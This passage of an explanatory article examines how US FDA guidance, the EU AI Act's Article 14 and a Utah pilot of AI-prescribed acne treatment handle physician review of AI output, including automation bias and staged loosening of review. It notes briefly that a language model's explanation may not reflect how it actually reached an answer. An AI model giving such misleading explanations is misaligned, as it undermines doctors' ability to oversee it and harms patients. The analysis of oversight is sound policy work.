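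In one of the FDA's examples of software that fails its test, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not tell the doctor which facts in the record it considered or which mattered most, so the doctor can't review the basis for its advice. A language model can easily produce an explanation that seems to supply this information, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the doctor may not know enough about the disease to judge it.

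These recommendations make review possible, but they don't establish that it catches errors. The FDA says developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases", and it sets no minimum share of errors that users should catch. Software that meets all four conditions needs no FDA clearance, so the agency may never see evidence of how doctors use it.

The guidance discusses automation bias mainly as a problem of urgent decisions. Software for time-critical decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation together under this condition. That is sensible for emergencies, but most rare disease diagnosis isn't urgent, and extra time doesn't remove the bias. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled physicians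 even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act addresses human review more directly. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include most AI sold for diagnosis. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

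None of this applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. The rules could change again before then, because a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for AI in these devices (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

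The word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask whether oversight works, but Article 14 sets no test of effectiveness and no minimum level of performance for reviewers. Technical standards could set both, though CMS says delays to standards were one reason for the postponement.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Those same physicians had been trained to judge a model's answers. The competence requirement is more promising but hard to apply to rare diseases. A hospital could reasonably call a good general neurologist competent to review a model's suggestions about nerve disease, even if they had never seen most of the diseases the model might name.

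The existing device rules apply until 2028. Prof. Valmed already had European certification when the ALLIANCE trial found no gain in first-place accuracy among physicians who used it. Certification therefore does not guarantee that a tool will help doctors diagnose rare diseases better.

Regulators could ask for more direct evidence. A developer could mix wrong suggestions with right ones, show them to the kind of doctor who will use the product, and report how many wrong suggestions the doctors catch and how many right ones they reject. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial much like this with 44 physicians, so the cost should not be prohibitive. But neither American nor European rules would cover every use. Both depend on the purpose for which a company sells its software, so they may not apply when a doctor pastes a patient's record into a general chatbot.

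### Review that loosens as cases accumulate

Utah is trying a different approach, in which the amount of review depends on results. On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other skin treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne. Acne is not rare and the treatments are fairly safe, which is partly why the state allowed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of review:

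| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, by two independent physicians | Before they reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | Weekly physician review | After the AI has issued them |
| 3 | A monthly sample of at least 10% | After the AI has issued them |

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient it has to refuse or pass to a person, such as someone who is pregnant or has severe acne. A serious adverse event returns the whole pilot to full review. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for medical harm caused by the AI.

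The office says the results must hold across hundreds of cases, but in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser puts the first stage at 100 patients and the second at about 500. One hundred patients is a small sample for catching uncommon mistakes. Even if an AI missed no hard stops in 100 patients who each had one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Most acne patients won't have a hard stop, so the uncertainty would be greater.

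Utah comes closer than the FDA guidance or Article 14 to testing whether oversight works, because it requires a measured rate of agreement between physicians and the AI before review loosens. But agreement doesn't show that the AI is accurate. If physicians see the AI's recommendation before they judge it, automation bias will raise the agreement rate, and physicians who approved everything would produce 100% agreement. It would be safer to have some physicians choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice, and then compare the two. Utah also has outside auditors examine the AI's decisions, which should help.

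A hospital could copy parts of this for rare diseases, such as the hard stops and the return to full review after a serious error. The loosening of review would be much harder to copy. In another Utah pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, the company Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before review could loosen. The state now requires 250 for each group of medicines, because good results with one group are weak evidence about another. The same reasoning applies to diseases, but a hospital may see a particular rare disease once in ten years, so it would never collect enough cases to justify relaxing its review.
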